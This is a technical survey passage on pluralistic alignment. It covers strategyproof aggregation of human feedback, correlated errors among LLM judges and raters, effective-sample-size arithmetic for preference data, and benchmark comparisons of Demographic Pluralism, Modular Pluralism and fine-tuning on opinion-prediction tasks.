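Someone still has to identify unreliable feedback, and disagreement between groups isn't evidence of it, because the groups are supposed to differ. It is better to check within a group, for example by asking some members the same questions twice or having them rate the finished model's replies. Xu and Jurgens's NUTMEG method applies the Dawid–Skene idea within groups. It estimates annotators' competence but infers a separate true label for each demographic group. Because it assumes a single truth within each group, it can still misclassify a minority in that group as careless raters.

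### When people exaggerate

Some feedback is deliberately unreliable. People who know how a developer will use their answers may distort them to get a model they like better. As noted in the section on pooled training, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such misreporting among the unsolved problems of alignment.

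Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they can only choose between two replies, because the Bradley–Terry model infers a stronger preference from more consistent choices. A group with a true preference gap of 1 chooses its favorite 73% of the time. If its members agree to choose it 95% of the time, the fitted gap becomes 2.94, almost three times as large. A group can therefore gain influence by coordinating its choices, while honest raters who hesitate lose influence.

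Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study training on the preferences of several labelers who each want to steer the result. They prove that one strategic labeler can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model, for example by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the replies that nobody cares about. MaxMin-RLHF is also open to manipulation.

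A rule for combining labelers' feedback is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying about their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with k labelers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof rule may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward. Their proof uses a theorem about voting, which implies that such a rule must either always follow the same labeler or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for the other labelers.

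The remedy is to give up a little of each goal. The software estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median of those values, and picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic reading of the data. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people value a feature at 1, 2 and 3, the mean and median are both 2. If the third person claims 30 instead, the mean rises to 11 but the median stays at 2. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeler provides more data, though the proof assumes that a model can adjust every feature independently of the others.

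The median's resistance to extreme ratings also makes it a poor way to serve small groups with urgent needs. If 95 students in 100 don't care whether a chatbot mentions the Pell Grant and five care a great deal, the median rating for mentioning it is zero.

Groups that supply whole reward models have more room to exaggerate than individual raters do. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine hospitals or company departments sharing the cost of one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and its rewards, and the provider trains the model on the sum of the rewards, weighted by group size. The paper proves that if a group prefers some replies to others and places a positive value on every reply, it always gains by understating the value of its least favorite.

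They then simulated two groups with Llama 2 7B, one that wanted harmless replies and one that wanted funny ones. Each group could overstate its size, or polarize its report by subtracting some of the other group's rewards from its own. Each tactic led to a model that the group using it liked better. To reduce computation, they had the provider choose among merged models instead of training a new one for each report.

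Multiplying separately tuned models has the same weakness, because it leads to the same formula as training on a sum of rewards. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) applies this formula to advertisers who want a chatbot to mention their products. Each advertiser's reported reward goes into an exponent. With a penalty strength of 1, reporting a reward of 1 for a reply multiplies its odds relative to a reply worth nothing to anyone by 2.7, and reporting 3 multiplies them by 20.

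Averaging limits how far a group can shift the combined output by lying about its preferences. Suppose two groups have equal weights, and their honest probabilities of "yes" are 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. Both averaging and multiplying then give 50%. If group 1 wants the combined figure to be 60%, it has to report 80% under averaging, and even reporting 100% only raises the result to 70%. Under multiplying, reporting 77% is enough, and reporting 100% makes the system always answer "yes".

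Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, found another advantage of averaging. In their auction, advertisers' models write an ad together, one token at a time, and each advertiser's bid sets its model's weight. A higher bid always moves the result toward the bidder's own distribution with averaging, but might not with multiplying. In their example, the models give three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.4. Multiplying with equal weights gives the first token 56%, so an advertiser that raises its bid from zero to match its rival's moves that token's probability away from the 50% both advertisers want.

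Dütting and colleagues' auction lets advertisers choose their bids but assumes that they submit honest models, since it seems implausible that anyone could usefully distort a model's token probabilities. Soumalias and colleagues reply that the auction is easy to manipulate if advertisers can submit dishonest models. For groups, the second view seems safer, because a member can easily distort a model by training it on exaggerated feedback, without the difficult work of planning the distortion token by token.

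Charging groups for their influence can make truthfully reporting their preferences the best strategy. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the others' total benefit, and truthful reporting was the best strategy in every case they simulated. Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group. Soumalias and colleagues avoid this by generating a set of candidate replies, reweighting them by the reported rewards, and drawing one. With their payments, truthful reporting is still the best strategy even when the set of candidates is small.

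Payments suit advertisers, who expect to buy influence. They are harder to defend for a public chatbot, because a religious minority would have to pay for having different preferences, while a group that wants what everyone else wants would pay almost nothing.

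## What each approach assumes about the independence of feedback sources

If ten raters all make the same mistakes, a developer learns little more from them than from one, even if each is careful and honest. Independence depends on how the sources' errors relate to one another, not on how reliable each source is. How much independence a developer needs depends on what the sources are used for.

When a developer wants to establish a fact, such as whether a medicine is safe for children, a second expert's opinion helps only to the extent that the second expert could have made different mistakes from the first.

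Independence matters less to a developer who wants to represent a population, because correlated opinions do no harm. If nurses and doctors agree because they trained in the same hospitals, their agreement is still real. But the models representing nurses and doctors can each be wrong about their group, and if both are wrong in the same direction, combining them doesn't correct the error.

### Why more opinions should help

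The best-known argument for asking more people is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, independently of the others. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100% accuracy. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

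A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other may still see the same evidence and share the same habits of thought, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of trials, where each juror is right 75% of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each juror is right only 30% of the time. A very large jury gets almost all the sound cases right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at about 90%. The correlation between two jurors being right is only about 0.09, which would be easy to overlook.

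Dietrich and List argued in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) that in courtrooms and on many expert panels, what really happened usually affects the votes only through a shared body of evidence. Extra jurors can help interpret that evidence correctly, but they can't correct errors in it.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses voters who each copy a common leader's answer with probability π and otherwise decide alone. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Models tuned from one base model resemble these voters, with the base model as the leader. Under the same assumptions, if each tuned model copied the base model's answer to a factual question 60% of the time, the correlation between any two of their votes would be 0.36.

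### How pooling rules count repeated opinions

Any rule for combining probabilities assumes something about whether the sources are independent. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and three advisers each raise it to 0.7 after looking at evidence. If their evidence was separate, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 343 to 27, a probability of 0.927. If they all read the same report, the probability stays at 0.7 because there is only one piece of evidence.

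Multiplying can give either answer. With an exponent of one for each adviser, the result is 0.927. With exponents that sum to one, as in the version used to combine groups' models, it is 0.7. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the cases in between. For N equally good advisers whose probabilities are well calibrated (claims they rate at 70% turn out true 70% of the time), each exponent should be

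1 / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the advisers' log-odds once the true answer is fixed.

| Correlation between the three advisers | Exponent for each | Sum of exponents | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.927 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0.893 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.700 |

Averaging gives 0.7 in every row, so it works best when the advisers largely repeat each other. Kahn tested this with ten simulated advisers. Multiplying with exponents of one did as well as the best method when the advisers were independent, but got much worse as the correlation and the number of advisers rose. Averaging did clearly worse than the best method at low correlations and about as well at a correlation of 0.5.

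Advisers can also share a starting point. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists three conditions for multiplying with exponents of one: the advisers are calibrated, they start from the same prior probability, and their observations are independent given the truth. The simplest form of the formula also needs an even prior. Suppose three advisers start with a 70% prior on a claim and learn nothing new. Each reports 0.7, but multiplying turns this into 0.927. Kahn's version prevents this error by removing the extra copies of the prior.

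The models of three groups overlap in the same way, because each contains the reference model it started from. Multiplying them with exponents of one counts the reference model three times. Dividing by π_ref² removes the extra copies and leaves

π_ref(y|x) × exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / β) / Z(x).

A developer would get this model by training on the groups' average reward with β a third as large. For preferences, then, using exponents that sum to one doesn't imply that the groups copied each other. The sum of the exponents only determines how strongly the system favours the replies with the highest average reward.

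The weights in an average can also depend on an unstated assumption about which sources share evidence. Suppose two advisers give a probability of 0.9 after reading the same report, and a third gives 0.3 based on separate evidence. Equal weights produce an average of 0.7, but counting the report only once produces 0.6. Weights based on population shares don't need this correction, because each group should count in proportion to its size even if another group holds the same view for the same reason.

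### The effective number of sources

The sum of Kahn's exponents is also a measure of how much the advisers are worth together:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If n estimates have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reviews similar results for experts and argues that strong dependence is the main difficulty in combining their opinions.

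Ten sources are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and to 1.8 if it is 0.5. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds two.

### How often language models err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

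On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. To see how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns, allowing for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted for independent voters |
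|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, main dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three datasets with human labels, the majority vote fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction. Weighting the models by accuracy or estimating their error rates with Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. On the main dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a simple majority. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

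Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time on the main dataset, while independent voters of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

Some disagreement is therefore a good sign. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split with at least two on each side on about 61% of questions. If a panel splits much less often than such a calculation predicts, its advisers may be making the same errors, although easy questions can also make splits less common.

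Comparing the models' 2.18 votes with nine overstates the problem, because some items are more contentious than others, and this alone makes errors correlated. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item. These draws were independent for any given item, yet by the same formula they were worth only 5.8 votes on the main dataset. Nine such draws would be worth about 5.5 votes, which is still well above the models' 2.18.

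*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors in a much larger collection of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

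On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. Two Llama models, one of them apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was above 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them, so a developer can't rely on brand names to judge whether two models are independent.

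### A correlated panel can still be useful

A panel with a low effective number of independent votes can still outperform its best judge, as an Amazon experiment shows. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each, giving 21 judges, to check product descriptions, for example whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

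This comparison somewhat favours the panel, because the researchers accepted 86% of the reference labels without human review when the panel's majority agreed with the label their software had originally assigned. But an expert who audited 400 of these labels found only 12 clearly wrong, so the panel's high accuracy is probably real.

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, but whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how good the members are. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) illustrates this with models that predict brain activity. Across random sets of 20 models, average error correlation alone explained 5% of the variation in how well the set did and average member accuracy alone explained 23%, while the two together explained 97%.

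Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two influences. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, while reducing each model's error rate to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

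Their measurements on 15 open models followed the same pattern. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer who replaces a good model with a worse one for diversity may therefore gain nothing.

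### From judging tasks to group preferences

These experiments measured errors against one correct answer, but a group's preferences don't have one. Even Kohli's correct answers were partly matters of opinion, since at least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 18% of the items in the main dataset. If 55% of people choose one label and all nine models choose the label that the other 45% prefer, the formula counts nine shared errors. The models aren't wrong to represent the minority view, but none of them represents the majority view.

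The results are therefore good evidence that a developer can't get nine different perspectives by querying nine general-purpose models, but they don't show whether the same is true of models tuned or prompted to represent particular groups. Kohli notes that prompting models to adopt personas could change how their errors correlate, but didn't test this.

One of Kim and colleagues' datasets comes closer to a matter of taste. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. Two models' errors typically had a correlation of about 0.65. But both errors were measured against the same human rating, so any quirk of the human rater counts as an error that the models share, and the true correlation is probably lower.

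The error of a group's model is its prediction minus the group's real share. Suppose six groups of equal size each have a model that is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the average of the six models is typically off by about 4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7.6 points. If every model overstates support by 10 points, the average also overstates it by 10 points.

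*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies this last problem in panels of models that score replies. Adding judges reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from judges that, for example, give every reply nearly full marks. *ROPOLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which can withstand bad scores from just under half the panel. This makes sense when there is a true score. If applied to groups, it would discount a minority whose opinions lie far from everyone else's, much as Dawid–Skene treats people with unusual tastes as careless.

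Independence also matters when people misjudge what they would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the jury theorem in which each person votes on what is best for themselves, and the correct result is whatever is best for most of them. Suppose reply A would suit 60% of people better, and everyone picks the reply that suits them 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, A gets about 56% of the votes in a large group, so the majority result is right even though A's share is below 60%. If misleading wording instead makes a quarter of the people A suits choose B, and nobody else makes a mistake, A gets only 45% and loses, and asking more people with the same wording won't correct this.

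### Groups' models with a common base

Most of the systems in the earlier sections create several group models by tuning or prompting one base model. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how strongly these models' errors correlate, so the evidence is indirect.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares low-rank adaptation with another small add-on, both trained on the same tasks from the same base model. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method learned to answer, the other method also learned 73% to 91%, depending on the base model. This suggests that the base model and the data determine much of what tuning achieves, whichever method a developer uses. The overlap should be smaller between models tuned for different groups, because they learn from different feedback.

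Prompting one model in several ways appears to provide even less independence than using different models. In the Amazon experiment, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges that used different models. Three judges from three model families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. This is a concern for systems that average many prompted personas, although checking product descriptions is a long way from predicting opinions. (Some of these systems also treat a person's traits, such as age and religion, as independent of one another, an assumption that the next section covers.)

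Tuning every group's model from the same base model could distort a population estimate. Suppose two groups of equal size answer "yes" 80% and 20% of the time, so the population figure is 50%. The base model answers "yes" 90% of the time, and each tuned model's rate is a weighted average of 30% the base model's rate and 70% its group's rate. The tuned models then answer "yes" 83% and 41% of the time, which gives a population estimate of 62%.

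| | Group 1's model | Group 2's model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Base model at 90% | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| Base model at 50% | 71% | 29% | 50% |

When the base model is at 90%, both groups' models err upward and the average is 12 points too high. Dividing the population into more groups wouldn't change this, because every new model would inherit the same tendency. When the base model is at 50%, the errors have opposite signs and cancel in the average, even though each group's model is still wrong by 9 points.

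This kind of pull towards a common answer is plausible. The usual training penalty is designed to keep a tuned model near its reference model, and Cao and colleagues found that their tuned models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did. In *Modular Pluralism*, the same main model produces all six distributions that the system averages, so any slant in that model can affect all six.

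Using a different base model for each group might reduce the shared errors, but the proof that multiplying is equivalent to training on the average reward would not apply. That proof requires every group's model to start from the same reference model. Averaging has no such requirement.

If the system sends each user to their own group's model and never combines the outputs, independence between the models matters less, because only one model's errors affect each user. But if all the groups' models give the same answer, a developer still can't tell whether the groups agree or the models have all kept the base model's answer.

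A developer could check whether the models' errors are in the same direction across groups by testing the models on survey questions that weren't in the training data. Each error is the model's prediction minus its group's real share. The groups shouldn't overlap, because the same respondents would then contribute to several real shares, and chance variation in the survey would look like an error that the models share.

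### Repeated raters in training data

Fine-tuning depends on independence too, although the assumption is harder to see because it is part of the loss. Reward models and DPO both minimise a sum over comparisons,

loss = − Σ log sigmoid(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply)).

Adding the logarithms of the choices' probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, with each choice given full weight. This is correct only if the choices are independent once the rewards are known. But a person who likes long replies tends to choose them every time, so their fiftieth comparison adds less information than a new person's first.

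Suppose a developer wants to know how much a group likes long replies and collects 50 ratings from each of 20 people, 1,000 in total. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each person's 50 ratings are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 8.5 independent ones. All the ratings together are equivalent to about 169 independent ratings, but the loss treats them as 1,000 independent ratings.

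| Raters | Ratings from each | Total ratings | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 48 |

If the same 20 people rate twice as many replies, the effective number of ratings rises only from 169 to 183, and it can't exceed 200 however many they rate. If 60% of their original 1,000 choices favour the longer reply, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 independent ratings.

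The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, since there seems to be no published estimate for preference data. With a correlation of 0.02, the 1,000 ratings would be equivalent to about 505 independent ones, and with 0.3, only 64. In the study where ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, they repeated their choice 68% of the time, which implies a correlation of at most 0.36 between two judgments of the same pair. This is a rough upper limit, because judgments of different pairs should usually correlate less.

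Collecting many comparisons from each person makes the data look more informative than they are, although it doesn't systematically bias the fitted rewards if everyone supplies the same number. Training can then fit the habits of 20 people as if the whole group shared them, and the usual check for overfitting may miss this. If a developer tests on a random tenth of the comparisons, nearly all of them come from people who are also in the training data, so a model that has learned those people's habits will score well. Setting aside all the comparisons from some of the raters is a better test.

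Pooled training also gives more weight to groups whose raters supply more comparisons. Suppose two groups are equally large and have 20 raters each, but the first group's raters supply 50 comparisons each and the second group's supply 10. The first group then makes up 50% of the population but accounts for 83% of the terms in the loss. With a within-person correlation of 0.1, its data are equivalent to 169 independent comparisons and the second group's to 105, so the first group provides about 62% of the information.

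Training a model for each group and combining the models' outputs avoids this imbalance, because the developer chooses the group weights separately from the amount of data. In pooled training, a developer who knows which group each comparison came from can get a similar result by giving each group's comparisons the same total weight in the loss. With either method, a few prolific raters can still dominate their own group unless the developer limits each person's weight.

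Feedback from language models needs the same caution. In the Amazon experiment, judges that used the same model with different prompts had an error correlation of 0.53. If one model simulates a thousand different raters and every pair has that correlation, together they provide less information than two independent raters.

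## Measured results and costs of the two approaches

Few experiments have tested fine-tuning and output aggregation on the same questions. In the most direct one, from September 2026, Wu and colleagues compared Demographic Pluralism, their method of averaging many prompted viewpoints, with the survey training introduced by Cao and colleagues. Both methods predict how a country's population would answer a multiple-choice question.

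### How Demographic Pluralism works

Demographic Pluralism uses population statistics but no survey answers. It handles each question and country in five steps:

1. A language model picks the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and the model can add education, religion and ethnicity.
2. The software lists every combination of these traits, such as Christian men aged 15 to 64 with a university education, and estimates each one's share of the population. It drops combinations with a share of zero, and a language model then drops those it judges implausible.
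3. For each remaining group, a model invents a typical member and writes one to three different views that this person might hold on the question.
4. A model answers the question from each view, which gives one answer distribution per view.
5. The software averages the distributions within each group, then across groups.

On average, this produces 32 groups and 88 views for each question and country.

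In one question, Pakistanis were asked whether protecting the environment should come first even if it reduces growth and jobs. One of the invented people, Muhammad, a 25-year-old salesman from Karachi, was given two views. The model agreed (completely or mostly) with a probability of 0.88 when answering from the view that the environment should come first, and 0.28 when answering from the view that it should be balanced with jobs. The average of the answers from all eleven views came close to the real answers.

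| | Completely agree | Mostly agree | Mostly disagree | Completely disagree | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 30% | 30% | 23% | 16% | |
| Demographic Pluralism | 28% | 32% | 23% | 17% | 0.019 |
| Prompt naming the country | 26% | 52% | 12% | 10% | 0.169 |
| Modular Pluralism | 24% | 50% | 9% | 17% | 0.177 |

This is a hand-picked illustration. The method's typical distance is about 0.27.

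### The comparison with fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues used 2,088 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers from 131 countries. They randomly split the questions, each with all its countries' answers, into 730 for training, 167 for validation and 1,191 for testing. They trained an adapter for each of four base models with 4 to 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance on the test questions, where lower is better.

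| Method | Trained on survey answers | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | No | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | No | 0.393 | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Modular Pluralism | No | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | No | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

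Fine-tuning did better than Demographic Pluralism on Mistral 7B and worse on the other three models. Its distances ranged from 0.217 to 0.539, while Demographic Pluralism's ranged from 0.270 to 0.292, so Demographic Pluralism was the safer choice for a developer who has to use a particular base model. But the fine-tuned Mistral had the best score in the table. A developer with survey data could tune all four models and compare them on the validation questions, and would probably keep Mistral.

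Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on real answers left it further from people's answers (0.539) than a simple prompt did (0.394). The training loss rewards matching those answers, so this strange result looks more like a failed or overfitted training run than a general weakness of fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues ran each method only once in this comparison, and they attribute the wide range of results to sensitivity to the base model.

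The scoring may also have disadvantaged fine-tuning. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 for every method, which sharpens a model's probabilities. If this affected the probabilities they scored, it would have turned a correct 60–40 split into roughly 98–2. Averaging dozens of sharpened distributions would distort the result much less, because different views favour different answers. The tuned Mistral's good score suggests that sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

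For 19 of the countries, the researchers also tested the learned weights of Wang and colleagues. Demographic Pluralism had the lower distance on all four models, at 0.265 to 0.291 compared with 0.290 to 0.360. Its lead shrank to between 0.004 and 0.020 on a measure that accounts for the order of the answers.

The size of Demographic Pluralism's lead over Modular Pluralism is uncertain. Its distance was 13–25% lower across all 2,088 questions, but only 4–14% lower on the test questions. Modular Pluralism's distance with Qwen2.5 fell from 0.355 on the full set to 0.308 on the test questions, while the other methods scored almost the same on both. A random choice of test questions shouldn't change one method's score that much and barely affect the others.

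### Several views matter more than demographics

To find out which parts of the method help, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the distance on all the questions.

| Version | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Same five traits for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |
| Several views, no demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
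| One view per group | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |

Keeping the groups but writing only one view for each lowered the scores most. With several views and no demographic information except the country, the method still scored about as well as Modular Pluralism. Varied views can therefore help a lot even when they don't represent particular communities. This is consistent with the possibility, raised in the section on averaging, that some of Modular Pluralism's improvement came from averaging itself and not from its communities' opinions.

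This is probably because a model asked for two or three different views usually argues more than one side, so the average spreads probability over several answers. That should help most when the public is divided, and it did. In the 57% of cases where no answer had more than 60% support, Demographic Pluralism's distance with Mistral was 0.26, compared with 0.32 for Modular Pluralism. In the rest, the distances were 0.32 and 0.34.

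Qwen3 32B wrote more detailed and varied people and views than Mistral 7B, but using them didn't improve the result. The distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279.

### Equal weights and independent traits

Giving all groups equal weight worked slightly better than weighting them by population share, even though population shares are the right weights if every group's prediction is accurate. The distance was 0.268 instead of 0.275 for Qwen2.5, and the difference was less than 0.002 for Mistral. The scores in the tables above use equal weights, so in one Belgian example a group with about 12% of the population counts as much as one with about 0.02%.

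Wu and colleagues explain this by showing that the predictions for larger groups had larger errors, so population weights give more influence to the worse predictions. In the poorest countries, the error was 14% higher for the largest third of groups than for the smallest third, compared with 2% higher in the richest countries.

One weakness of this explanation is that the researchers measured each group's error against the whole country's answers rather than the group's own. If a group's members think differently from the rest of their country, a correct prediction for that group would count as an error. The link between size and error was also very weak. Wu and colleagues don't recommend equal weights as a general rule.

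The population shares are rough because the method assumes that traits such as age and religion are independent. Suppose 20% of a country's people are over 65 and 30% have no religion. The software multiplies the two figures to estimate that 6% are both. If older people are more religious, the true figure might be 2%, and non-religious people over 65 would get three times the weight they should. Wu and colleagues assume independence because few countries publish figures for every combination of traits.

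The plausibility check removes almost half of the possible combinations, but it doesn't correct the shares of those it keeps. It can also remove real minorities that the language model rates as unlikely. With equal weights, the estimated shares have no effect on the average, so errors in them can't explain the scores in the tables. Those errors may partly explain why population weights did worse.

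### The check against real subgroups

Wu and colleagues also checked whether errors within countries were cancelling out. They used individual survey records to calculate how people with the same combination of traits had answered. They could do this for 79% of the groups, because the rest were in 17 countries without public records.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Distance from countries' answers | Distance from subgroups' answers |
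|---|---|---|
| Several views per group | 0.211 | 0.267 |
| One view per group | 0.314 | 0.381 |

Writing several views reduced the distance by about a third for countries and by 30% for subgroups, so the improvement doesn't come only from errors cancelling out. But this doesn't show that the method captures how the groups differ, because spreading probability more widely brings a prediction closer to the views of almost any divided group. A stronger test would give every subgroup its country's predicted distribution and measure how much worse the scores became.

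All the questions in the study are multiple-choice and come from the same collection of surveys. In the comparison with fine-tuning, Mistral 7B wrote all the viewpoints, so they may share its mistakes. The study compared averaging these prompted views with a single model that was fine-tuned on pooled data and saw the country's name in the prompt. It didn't test separately trained models for each group.

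### Tests on health questions

Averaging appears less effective when a reply must cover many points of view. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 18,846 health-related items on subjects such as vaccination, abortion and organ donation. They used it to compare Modular Pluralism with a one-sentence instruction to reflect diverse values or, for survey questions, the real-world share of people giving each answer.

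For written replies, the score is the share of relevant values that a reply covers. For "abstain from vaccination", the relevant values include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. For each value, a separate model checks whether any sentence in the reply expresses it. The table averages the published results for eight models that had received ordinary alignment training.

| Method | Values covered (higher is better) | Distance, health polls (lower is better) | Distance, moral dilemmas (lower is better) |
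|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 26.1% | 0.374 | 0.311 |
| One-sentence instruction | 30.5% | 0.367 | 0.255 |
| One community model's comment | 22.8% | 0.456 | 0.341 |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.1% | 0.324 | 0.220 |

The simple instruction covered more values than Modular Pluralism on all eight models, but Modular Pluralism did better on average on the polls and dilemmas. For written replies, Modular Pluralism summarises comments instead of averaging distributions, so its poor coverage isn't evidence against averaging. Researchers again chose the target for the dilemmas, so only the polls measure the fit to a population.

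Some of the gap in coverage comes from length. A longer reply has more sentences that might express a value, and ChatGPT's replies averaged 11.6 sentences with the simple instruction and 5.2 under Modular Pluralism. In a separate test on 100 prompts, human raters and GPT-4 both chose the simple instruction's replies over Modular Pluralism's more often than the reverse, though the humans judged Modular Pluralism more favorably than GPT-4 did.

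Shetty and colleagues also examined the community models' comments before the main model summarised them. The six comments together covered 47.8% of the values, so the summariser lost more than half of the values they covered. When the researchers replaced the tuned community models with six prompted roles, such as a patient or a community health worker, the comments covered 44.2%. With ten roles, they covered 49.4%. Fine-tuning the community models therefore improved coverage very little on this task.

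Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, turned that idea into a system called EthosAgents. For each situation, a language model invents six people who differ in their core value, ethical framework, sense of rights and duties, emotion and role. Another model writes a comment from each person's perspective. The main model uses these comments the same way as in Modular Pluralism.

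| Values covered | One-sentence instruction | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% |
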